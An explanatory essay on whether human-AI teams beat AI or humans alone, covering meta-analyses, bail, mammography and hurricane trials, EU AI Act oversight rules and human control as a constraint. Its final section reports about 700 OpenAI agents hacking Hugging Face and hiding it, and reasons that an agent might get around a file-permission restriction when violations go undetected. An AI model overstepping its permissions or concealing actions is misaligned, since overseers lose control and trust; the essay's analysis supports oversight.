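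The researchers reviewed only 30 papers at each stage, and an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 then re-examined another 30 at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of those about abstracts and 83% of those about full papers, and it found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size. With no errors found in 30 papers, almost a tenth of all papers could still contain errors. The sample is also too small to show how many of the roughly 13,000 papers that the agents rejected on the abstract were eligible.

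A better reason to trust the overall pattern is that Vaccaro and colleagues had already found it in 2024, in a conventional meta-analysis of almost entirely different studies. They pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. They included only experiments that reported results for the human, the AI and the team. The average effect was +0.64 for augmentation and −0.23 for complementarity.

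### Which member was better alone

In the 2024 analysis, the results depended heavily on whether the human or the AI performed better alone. When the human was better, the team beat both members, outperforming the human by an average g of 0.46. When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI by an average of 0.54 but better than the unaided human by 0.74. Augmentation was therefore greatest in the experiments with the least complementarity.

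The fake reviews and bird pictures described earlier fit this pattern. The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, but the team beat it only on the bird pictures, where people alone were also better than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

That may be true, but the pattern could arise without it. Suppose a person has the final say and the same habits on every task. When she and the AI disagree, she keeps her own answer 90% of the time if she is right and 60% of the time if the AI is right. (The clinicians in four of the seven datasets described earlier behaved roughly like this.) Here is what she achieves on three sets of 1,000 cases, in each of which both members are wrong on 50:

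| Both right | Only human right | Only AI right | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 650 | 50 | 250 | 700 | 900 | 795 |
| 700 | 100 | 150 | 800 | 850 | 850 |
| 700 | 150 | 100 | 850 | 800 | 875 |

In the top row, the AI's advice helps her a lot, but the team gets 105 fewer cases right than the AI would alone. In the bottom row, the advice helps her much less, but the team gets more cases right than either would alone. She is equally good at judging the AI in every row. With her habits, the team beats the AI only if the number of cases that only she would get right is more than two thirds of the number that only the AI would get right. So if a developer's AI is well ahead of the staff, a team of this kind will probably do worse than the AI alone, even if the staff are reasonably good at spotting its mistakes.

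### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Both meta-analyses looked for features of experiments that go with better or worse results, which statisticians call moderators.

| Feature | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which member is better alone | Complementarity where the human is better, a loss where the AI is; more augmentation where the AI is better | More augmentation where the AI is better (p = 0.007) |
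| Type of task | A loss on decisions (−0.27), a possible gain on creating content (+0.19) | AI well ahead of people on decisions, about level on creating content |
| Human and AI do different parts | No significant difference | More augmentation (p = 0.005) and better results against the better member (p = 0.031) |
| AI explains its answer | No significant difference | More augmentation (p = 0.002) |
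| Type of participant | No significant difference | Less augmentation for crowd workers (p < 0.001) |

The effect of relative ability on augmentation has held up most clearly. The contrast between deciding and creating is harder to interpret. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues proposed that creative work suits teams because it mixes inspiration, where people may be better, with routine filling-in, which an AI can do. But the gain on creative tasks came from only 34 effects, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.48. The 2026 results suggest another possible reason for the contrast. If people and AI are about equally good at creative tasks, neither has much of an advantage for a person with the final say to lose.

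The newer result on dividing the work probably doesn't reverse the earlier one. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to the human and the AI in advance. They averaged +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the analysis could hardly have detected a benefit. The newer finding fits the fact-checking experiments described earlier, where giving people only the cases on which the AI was unsure worked better than having them decide everything. It doesn't establish that divided work usually produces complementarity, because one kind of team can do significantly better than another while both do worse than their better member alone.

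The new result on explanations is surprising because the 2024 analysis found they had so little effect that Vaccaro and colleagues advised researchers to pay them less attention. Perhaps a chatbot's explanation gives people facts and arguments they can use, whereas older systems often just highlighted influential words. But the new result concerns augmentation, so better explanations could bring people closer to the AI's level without taking them past it.

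Neither analysis can show that any of these features caused the better results, because experiments that share one feature tend to share others. The 2026 analysis also did not correct for testing many features. Testing ten irrelevant features gives about a 40% chance of finding at least one with p below 0.05, so the p-value of 0.031 for divided work deserves some caution.

### How far to trust the averages

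The complementarity average depends on which experiments researchers chose to run. The 2024 average of −0.23 corresponds to giving about 70% of the weight to experiments where the AI was better (−0.54) and 30% to those where the human was better (+0.46). An even split would have given an average of about −0.04. For a developer who knows whether the human or the AI is better at her task, the figure for that situation is more useful than the overall average.

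In the 2026 analysis, about 94% of the variation in complementarity results reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. Dropping the eight most unusual of the 54 experiments reduces the average loss from 0.35 to 0.20. The 54 may also be unrepresentative, since researchers may be more likely to measure the AI alone when they expect it to do well.

This comparison is slightly biased against teams. The analysts compare each team with whichever member scored higher in the experiment, and some of that member's lead may be luck. If the human and the AI were equally good, and each average came from 50 scores, the higher one would exceed its true value by about 0.08 standard deviations on average. That is too little to explain a loss of 0.35, and the bias disappears when one member is clearly better.

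The augmentation average is probably too high. In both meta-analyses, smaller experiments reported larger benefits over the unaided human, a common sign that small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Neither meta-analysis found significant evidence of this bias for complementarity.

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. The averages are therefore good evidence against adding a person with a general power to overrule a stronger AI, but weak evidence against teams in which a rule sends people selected cases, because few experiments tested such teams.

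Finally, neither average measures utility. A gain in speed counts as much as a gain in accuracy of the same number of standard deviations, and neither average includes the cost of the human's time.

### When only some outcomes are visible

In laboratory experiments, researchers usually know the right answer to every question, but in the field, decisions often determine which outcomes anyone can observe, as with the detained defendants and refused loans mentioned earlier. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem.

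Ben-Michael and colleagues showed that a randomised trial can get around part of the problem. In their Dane County trial, nobody could learn how a defendant who faced cash bail would have behaved on simple release. But the judge saw the formula's recommendation in a random selection of the 1,891 first arrests, so the defendants in cases with and without it should include about the same share of people who would commit no crime if released.

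Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group. Without the recommendation, the judge releases 600 people who stay out of trouble and 150 who don't. With it, the judge releases 580 and 140, so the recommendation prevents 10 mistaken releases. But 20 fewer harmless people go free, and since both groups contain equally many harmless people, 20 more of them must have faced bail. The recommendation therefore added 10 errors overall, even though nobody can tell which harmless people faced bail or how many did in total.

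The trial had no group in which the formula decided alone, but the formula produced a recommendation for everyone. Ben-Michael and colleagues give these counts for the cases in which the judge hadn't seen it:

| | Formula: release | Formula: cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: release | 510 | 195 |
| Judge: cash bail | 89 | 149 |

Replacing the judge with the formula would change only 284 decisions. In 195 of them, the judge released the defendant, so the outcome is known. If a quarter of these people committed a new crime, the rate in the whole sample, the formula would have been right in 49 cases and wrong in 146, making 97 more errors than the judge. The other 89 outcomes are unknown but could change that difference by at most 89 in either direction, so under this assumption the formula would have made between 8 and 186 more errors than the judge.

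The full method narrows such ranges by using both groups and by comparing similar defendants. When the researchers counted any new crime as the bad outcome, the results clearly favoured the judge if an unnecessary demand for bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken release. The results were inconclusive at lower ratios and did not favour the formula at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. The formula's main fault was that it was too harsh. It recommended bail for 36% of these defendants, while the judge imposed it on 25%. Llama 3, an older language model, was also harsher than the judge when given the same information.

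The researchers also found that the best rule was to show the judge the recommendation only for defendants with fairly high risk scores and a warning of violence, but this would have reduced errors by only about one percentage point. All these results are interim, from about 40% of the trial's cases. The researchers counted bail as correct for anyone who would have committed a crime if released, even if bail would not have prevented the crime.

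A developer can copy this design without ever letting the AI decide alone, by recording the AI's answer in every case and randomising whether the person sees it. This gives a direct estimate of how the advice affects the person's decisions, and a range for how the AI alone would compare. The range is narrow if the person and the AI seldom disagree. Each tool is worth testing this way because results from elsewhere may not transfer. Most of the bail judges described earlier did worse than their algorithm when they overrode it, but the Dane County judge seems to have done better than the formula.

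### Breast screening

Screening has a selective-labels problem too, because doctors investigate only the women whose mammograms look suspicious. A cancer that the readers miss may be found only when it causes symptoms, so a trial has to follow women for some time after screening.

The Swedish MASAI trial did this. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. Lund University explains that in the trial an AI gave each image a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the trial assigned 53,043 women to this arrangement and 52,872 to ordinary double reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final analysis,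 and Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, brings together the figures from all of the trial's reports:

| | AI and one or two radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that surfaced between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

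The team found more cancers without raising more false alarms, and the radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do. This is strong evidence in favour of the AI for a health service choosing between these two arrangements.

The benefit of finding the extra cancers is less clear. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 in the AI-supported group, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared later, and that smaller difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably wouldn't have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment for cancers that would never have done any harm. The trial didn't measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

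MASAI also had no group in which the AI read mammograms alone, so it can't show complementarity. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies published up to 2025, concludes that nobody has produced the evidence needed to replace radiologists. AI alone had an average AUC of 0.89, but its AUC in a new screening programme could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* includes AI alone, but in a model rather than a trial. In that model, AI alone missed the fewest cancers but raised 4,097 false alarms, and AI with human readers was better value.

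One compromise is to automate only the low-risk mammograms. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a retrospective study of 30,724 Norwegian examinations. The study estimated that sending radiologists only the examinations the AI rated high-risk could remove about 70% of human readings and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. If screening finds six cancers per 1,000 women and two people normally read each examination, this would miss one cancer for roughly every 8,600 readings saved. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what else the radiologists would do with the time and how much harm a later diagnosis causes.

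A much larger trial is now under way in England. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million.

### Other trials with doctors

Trials in colonoscopy have also found that AI helps doctors. Sánchez describes one with 685 patients, in which software pointed out possible adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer). It raised the share of patients with at least one adenoma found from 40.4% to 54.8%. Most of the gain came from small growths, and the trial didn't measure whether fewer people got cancer. The trial compared doctors who had the software with doctors who didn't, which makes sense because the software can't perform a colonoscopy by itself.

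Such comparisons can become misleading once the AI is in routine use. In one study that Sánchez cites, doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. If the doctors had lost skill, a new trial would show a larger benefit from the AI partly because the unaided doctors had become worse. But Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed, and other measures of detection didn't fall significantly.

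An AI that screens for eye disease has also been tested in the field without a specialist checking its answers. In a trial with 900 people with diabetes, it detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease. Both rates met targets set in advance with the US regulator. The trial didn't test whether having a specialist check the answers would have improved them.

### Physicians with a chatbot

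Results for open-ended diagnosis look more like the laboratory averages. In a randomised trial published in 2024, physicians, some of whom had access to OpenAI's GPT-4, worked through written cases. Sánchez reports that those with GPT-4 scored 76% for their diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, yet the physicians gained almost nothing from having access to it. Similarly, the radiologists in the X-ray experiment described earlier didn't benefit on average from an AI that was more accurate than they were.

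The trial put physicians at a disadvantage by using written cases, which gave the AI everything the researchers thought relevant. At a bedside, a physician chooses what to ask and sees things that nobody writes down. The trial therefore excluded much of the information a physician could add, and it can't show that GPT-4 would have outperformed physicians with real patients. It does show that giving physicians access to an AI that is better at diagnosis isn't enough to improve their answers.

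GPT-4 is also several generations old. Newer models are better at diagnosis, so a team would have to perform better to beat the model alone. But physicians have had more practice with chatbots since the trial, so it is a poor guide to how much of a current model's ability they would use.

Experiments in other professions suggest that the benefit of AI to people varies sharply from task to task. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment in which consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it on work the AI could do well, but were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct on a task slightly beyond its abilities. In another experiment, recruiters with a high-quality AI read applications less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. This conflicts with the finding that people gain more from a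 stronger AI, at least when they stop making an effort because the AI is strong.

People may not notice when an AI fails to help. Sixteen experienced software developers took 19% longer on their tasks in early 2025 when they could use AI tools, yet they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have since improved a great deal, but an organisation that judges its teams by asking staff could still make the same mistake.

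### Hurricane tracks

Hurricane forecasts are unusually easy to score because everyone can see where a storm went and no forecast changes its path, which avoids the problem of selective labels. They also provide a regular comparison between a leading AI alone and experts who can consult it, and medical trials lack such a comparison.

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center study the output of several computer models before they issue an official forecast. Since the 2025 season, those models have included one from Google DeepMind that uses AI, so a human-AI team now produces the official forecast.

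In the 2025 season, DeepMind's model alone predicted storm tracks more accurately than that team's official forecasts did.

One season has a limited number of storms, and forecasts for the same storm tend to share errors, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. Still, the forecasters are experienced professionals who get rapid feedback on every decision, so they should find it easier than crowd workers or bail judges to learn when to trust a model.

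Forecasters could test whether their adjustments help by recording the model's track for each storm before changing it and noting the reason for the change. They could then count how often changes made for each reason brought the forecast closer to the storm's actual path. If some reasons regularly led to improvements, they could keep making adjustments for those reasons and otherwise publish the model's track.

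## Can a less accurate team still be the right choice?

A developer can be right to choose a human-AI team even when the AI alone would make more correct decisions. Some errors may be much worse than others, the law may limit automation, or the person may provide something that accuracy doesn't measure, such as a way to challenge a decision. But organisations can also use these reasons to defend teams that aren't justified, so each reason needs testing.

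### When some errors are much worse

Suppose the AI in the running example checks 1,000 patients for a disease. It gets 850 right, misses 60 people who are ill and raises 90 false alarms. A doctor then checks the patients it called healthy and overrides it 90 times, correctly in 40 cases and wrongly in 50. The team gets 840 right, ten fewer than the AI alone, but it catches 40 more cases of the disease and adds 50 false alarms. If a missed disease counts as 10 units of harm and a false alarm as 1, the overrides prevent 400 units and add 50, a gain of 350 before subtracting the cost of the doctor's time.

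This result depends on which way the overrides go:

| Doctor's overrides | Right | Wrong | Change in correct decisions | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from "healthy" to "ill" | 40 | 50 | −10 | +350 |
| Half in each direction | 40 | 50 | −10 | −55 |
| All from "ill" to "healthy" | 40 | 50 | −10 | −460 |

In the middle row, the hospital could let the doctor add diagnoses but not remove them. That would turn the loss of 55 into a gain of 175.

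The AI might achieve some of this gain by itself with a better threshold. With these costs, it should call a patient ill whenever the chance of disease is above one in eleven. Suppose that lowering its threshold to one in eleven cuts the misses to 25 and raises the false alarms to 215. The AI alone then gets only 760 patients right, but its errors cost 465 instead of 690. The team's errors cost 340, so adding the doctor still reduces the cost by 125, but correcting the badly chosen threshold achieves almost two thirds of the original gain of 350 without the doctor. An evaluator who wants to know what the doctor contributes should first set the AI's threshold for the costs the hospital faces.

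Vaccaro and colleagues note that rare errors can be extremely harmful in fields like radiology and bail. They say including people there may be desirable even if the AI is cheaper and more accurate on average, provided that the people reduce the number of those errors. They suggest weighting each kind of error by its expected harm when measuring performance.

It is hard to check whether people reduce the number of very rare errors. In the example, the gain of 350 comes from 40 catches and has a standard error of about 64, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the doctor instead caught only two diseases that the AI missed, each costing 200, and still added 50 false alarms, the gain would again be 350, but its standard error would be about 283. A hospital couldn't be confident from this result that the doctor helps at all.

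### When the law limits automation

If law or ethics rules out using the AI alone, a team that gets 830 decisions right may be the best option left, because the unaided human gets only 800 right. But the developer should check exactly what the rule forbids, because a rule that requires human oversight may not require a human to make the decisions.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is a good example. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. The consolidated text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

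- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Only systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, need human confirmation in each case. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

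For other high-risk systems, the oversight has to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. On the wording of Article 14, an AI that sorts job applications by itself could comply if a trained person monitors the results and can reverse any decision, provided that much oversight suits the risk. This arrangement also counts as a human-AI team, because the person can affect the final decision. If this team gets about 850 decisions right and a team in which a person decides every case gets 830, the developer shouldn't choose the second team just because it is more accurate than an unaided human.

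Other laws may require more. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for some contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, suggests that organisations planning their oversight under the AI Act take cues from the GDPR.

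Article 14 also doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For systems that the Act classifies as high-risk because of their use, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. This group includes stand-alone systems in employment, education, migration and access to essential services (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). For AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation, Article 14 will apply from 2 August 2028.

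Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer's hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and never changes significantly may therefore never have to meet Article 14. In December 2026, the article does not force a developer to keep a human, but a developer whose product will still be changing in 2028 already has good reason to design for it.

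### What a person can provide besides accuracy

*A way to contest decisions.* When an AI refuses someone a loan, the applicant may know that it used an old address or confused two people with the same name. A right to appeal lets the applicant tell a human reviewer. It is in effect a deferral rule in which the people affected choose the cases. Suppose that 100 people appeal, that the AI was wrong about 50 of them, and that the reviewer judges 80% of the appeals correctly. She makes 40 right overrides and 10 wrong ones, so the team gains 30 correct decisions, far more than it would if she checked 100 cases at random.

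So contestability can be a reason to have a person hear appeals, but it usually isn't a reason to have a person decide every case. Appeals also don't correct every error, because nobody appeals against getting a loan they should have been refused, and people with little time or confidence may not appeal at all.

People may want someone to be accountable for a decision, which means having to give reasons for it and bearing consequences if it was careless. A doctor, unlike software, can lose her licence. But the accountable person doesn't have to make each decision. A manager who chose the AI, set its threshold and can withdraw it may be better to hold responsible than a clerk who confirms hundreds of its answers a day. A company can also be accountable if it has to pay for the harm.

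An organisation may accept a less accurate team so that people stay skilled enough to take over when the AI fails. Suppose it makes 1,000 decisions a day with an AI that is 85% accurate and unavailable ten days a year. If people get 80% right when they are in practice and 70% when they are not, the lost skill causes 1,000 extra errors a year. Having people decide everything unaided on one day a month would cause about 600 extra errors a year. If this much practice preserved their skill, it would be worth the lost accuracy.

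Keeping people on the team may not preserve their skill. The doctors in the colonoscopy study described earlier were on human-AI teams when their unaided detection rate fell. That is weak evidence of lost skill, but it doesn't support the idea that supervising an AI can substitute for doing the task.

A less accurate team can still be the right choice if the human protects against rare failures. An AI may fail in a way that never came up in testing, perhaps because a hospital buys a new scanner. Even if it shows no such failure in 10,000 test cases, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000. If one such failure is as bad as 1,000 ordinary errors, these failures could add the equivalent of 0.3 ordinary errors per case, twice the loss from the ordinary errors of an AI that is wrong 15% of the time. So even after a good test result, most of the expected harm could come from failures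 that the test didn't contain.

Protection against rare failures is perhaps the best reason to keep a human even when she makes the team less accurate, but it is easy to abuse because it seems to justify adding any human, whatever the drawbacks. She protects against a rare failure only if she would notice it and could stop it in time. If she has seen the AI be right thousands of times, she may have stopped looking. She can also cause rare failures herself, such as by overriding a correct warning. To justify including her, a developer should be able to name some plausible failures and show that she would catch them.

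### Blame without control

Many organisations say they have a "human in the loop" without showing that this person controls anything. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that such a person may take the blame for a system's failures. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator of a highly automated system absorbs moral and legal responsibility, which protects the technology's reputation. Her cases include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. After both accidents, people focused more on the operators' errors than on the design of the systems they used.

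In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. In his view, the policies do harm because they give false reassurance and make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for them.

The earlier results for bail judges and radiologists partly support Green. But most of the spinal X-ray team's overrides were right, and the judge in Dane County seems to have done better than the formula. An organisation therefore has to find out whether its own people can correct its algorithm.

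Green's proposal is compatible with this. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show empirical evidence that its planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before using the algorithm. Article 14 is less demanding. It requires effective oversight and lists what overseers must be able to do, but sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. Elsewhere, the Act requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

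Planting errors is one way to test oversight. Airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags to see whether the screener reacts. A hospital could slip known mistakes into an AI's output and count how many the doctor catches, along with how many good answers she rejects. It would have to make sure that no planted mistake reaches a patient. If the doctor reverses only 3 of 100 planted errors, she isn't in control, even if the procedures put her in charge. Planted errors can't test for failures nobody has imagined, but a person who misses the known ones will probably miss those too.

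Good records also help. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium website, describes a hypothetical clinician who overrides an AI's confident recommendation. If the log held only her name and the word "approved", the hospital couldn't show six months later which version of the model she used, what it displayed or what else she knew. It would also be easy to blame her for something she had no chance of catching.

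### Whose utility counts?

So far, "cost" has meant cost to whoever chooses the process. That may be very different from the cost to the people it decides about. Suppose a bank's AI refuses loans and a loan officer reverses 90 refusals. Of those borrowers, 40 repay and 50 default. The amounts below are invented:

| | Each loan repaid | Each default | Total for 90 loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | +$500 | −$2,000 | −$80,000 |
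| Borrowers | +$4,000 | −$1,000 | +$110,000 |

The bank would be rational to remove the loan officer, although the borrowers gain $30,000 more from keeping her than the bank loses. We can't conclude from this difference that keeping her is better overall, because a dollar may not matter equally to a borrower and a bank. But the bank's calculation only shows what is better for the bank.

A developer can also benefit from adding a human who makes decisions worse. Suppose a company that sells a diagnostic AI expects to pay $10 in compensation per decision if the AI decides alone, but only $4 if a hospital's doctor signs each decision. Even if her overrides reduce the number of correct decisions per 1,000 patients from 850 to 840, the company saves $6,000 by requiring her signature. The hospital pays for her time, ten more patients get the wrong answer, and she takes the blame for the AI's errors,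 a role Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

Legal liability, like that in Utah's agreement on AI acne prescriptions, can bring these interests closer together. But it covers only harm that somebody can prove and has the means to pursue, so it does little for a person who never learns that a better process would have given them the loan.

Deciding how much weight to give each kind of error is therefore partly political. In the Dane County trial, whether the judge clearly beat the formula depended on how bad an unnecessary demand for bail is compared with a mistaken release. A defendant and a possible victim may disagree about that, and measuring accuracy can't settle who is right. Averages also don't show who bears the errors. Ferrario and colleagues warn that a team can outperform both of its members overall while widening the gap in error rates between groups of people.

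### Complementarity as evidence

A patient whose doctor used an AI usually wants to know whether to believe the diagnosis, and isn't choosing between a doctor, an AI and a team of both. Ferrario and colleagues argue that complementarity matters mainly because it helps people in her position. They see it as evidence that a team is reliable, and think it should no longer be a goal in itself.

Ferrario and colleagues base their argument on reliabilism, a theory developed by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. They treat the human, the AI and the rules for how the two work together as one such process. If that process is reliable for the kind of task involved, the patient is justified in accepting the diagnosis, even though nobody yet knows whether it is right.

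They divide the evidence for reliability into three kinds:

- how well the process performs, including whether the team has beaten both of its members and how its errors fall across groups
- whether it meets the scientific standards of its field, for instance by predicting the right thing and stating its uncertainty properly
- whether the institution around it trains people, monitors results, controls updates and makes somebody accountable

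A record of complementarity is strong evidence of the first kind, because it shows that the process would have been less reliable if either member had worked alone. But a process can be reliable without complementarity. If an AI never errs, no team can beat it, yet a team in which the human always accepts its answer is perfectly reliable. Complementarity also doesn't guarantee reliability. If a human gets 52% of yes-or-no questions right, an AI 54% and the team 57%, the team is complementary but only slightly better than random guessing.

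Their example of a mathematics student called Jack shows that some kinds of evidence can be present without others. Jack does exercises with a free chatbot that often makes plausible mistakes. He asks it for alternative calculations, tests special cases and checks its answers against his textbook. He often catches its errors, and it sometimes catches his. This record gives his classmate Lloyd, who hasn't done the homework, some reason to trust their joint answers. Lloyd would have more reason if somebody had tested the chatbot on mathematics or if lecturers used it too. By contrast, patients of a dermatologist whose clinic audits her, her AI and the two together have all three kinds of evidence.

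Ferrario and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal requirement, because institutions might then aim for a yes-or-no label and neglect everything else that makes a process trustworthy. They would prefer to require institutions to monitor performance, report incidents and test again after an update, since a new version of the AI can make earlier results irrelevant.

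This answers the patient's question well, and the advice to regulators seems right, but the developer's comparison is still needed. A team can be reliable, well documented and properly supervised and still make more errors than the AI would alone, so a patient who is justified in believing the team's diagnosis might have been better off with the AI's. An institution might also collect easier evidence, such as training certificates, in place of evidence about errors, which would reproduce the nominal oversight that Green criticises.

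### Human control as a weight or a constraint

Some people value human control for its own sake, or because they expect it to matter in ways that nobody can estimate. A developer can account for it in two ways when choosing between options. She can add it to each option's value, for a total of V + k × C, where V is the value of the decisions minus their costs, C is the degree of human control and k is the value of one unit of control. Or she can set a minimum level of control and choose the option with the highest V among those that meet it.

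Suppose that out of 1,000 decisions, the AI alone gets 850 right, and a team in which a person reviews every case gets 830. If each correct decision is worth $50 and each review costs $2, the team loses $1,000 in accuracy and spends $2,000 on reviews, so it is worse by $3 per decision. A developer who gives human review a weight will choose the team only if she values review at more than $3 per decision. One who treats human review as a constraint will choose the team anyway. If a better AI gets 950 right alone and 880 with the team, the team's disadvantage rises to $5.50 per decision. This may change the first developer's choice but not the second's, and the second may not notice the increase unless she keeps measuring how well the AI does alone.

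Microsoft has proposed something like a constraint for its own AI models, although it concerns people's power to correct and stop an AI more than their approval of each decision. In September 2026, the company published a draft code that would require its AI never to resist correction or shutdown and to treat any violation of the code as a failure (BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, 2026). The draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and a model must fail at a task if the alternative is to work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, September 2026). Microsoft invited six weeks of public comment, and the code is meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026).

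The ranking matters because counting violations as failures isn't enough to deter them. Suppose an AI agent lacks permission to open a file it needs. It can report that it failed, or it can get around the restriction. If training gives a score of 1 for success and 0 for both honest failure and a detected violation, the violation scores better on average whenever it has any chance of escaping detection. A penalty for detected violations helps, but if the checks detect only 5% of them, the penalty has to be more than 19 times the value of success (0.95 × 1 = 0.05 × 19). The penalty also has to grow in proportion to the task's value, whereas a constraint rules out the violation however valuable the task is.

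Taken literally, an absolute priority for human control doesn't fit expected utility theory. It violates the continuity condition of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, because no benefit could make up for even a tiny increase in the chance of losing control. It would also be unworkable, since almost anything a powerful AI does might raise that chance. A practical constraint has to either apply to conduct that somebody can check, such as not resisting shutdown, or set a maximum acceptable risk of losing control.

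Constraints can also make an AI fail at a useful task when breaking the rule would have been harmless. The argument for accepting these failures is that the AI's own estimates may be wrong. As the off-switch model showed, an overconfident AI underestimates the value of its overseer, so it would also be a poor judge of when to make an exception. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, pointed to a recent incident as a reason for concern. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to hide what they had done.

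A written constraint works only if training makes the model follow it. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, a comparable document the company already uses in training, acknowledges that Claude models may not always behave as it describes. A developer who wants human control as a constraint therefore also needs a way to stop the system that works whether or not the model complies, and must test that method before relying on it.
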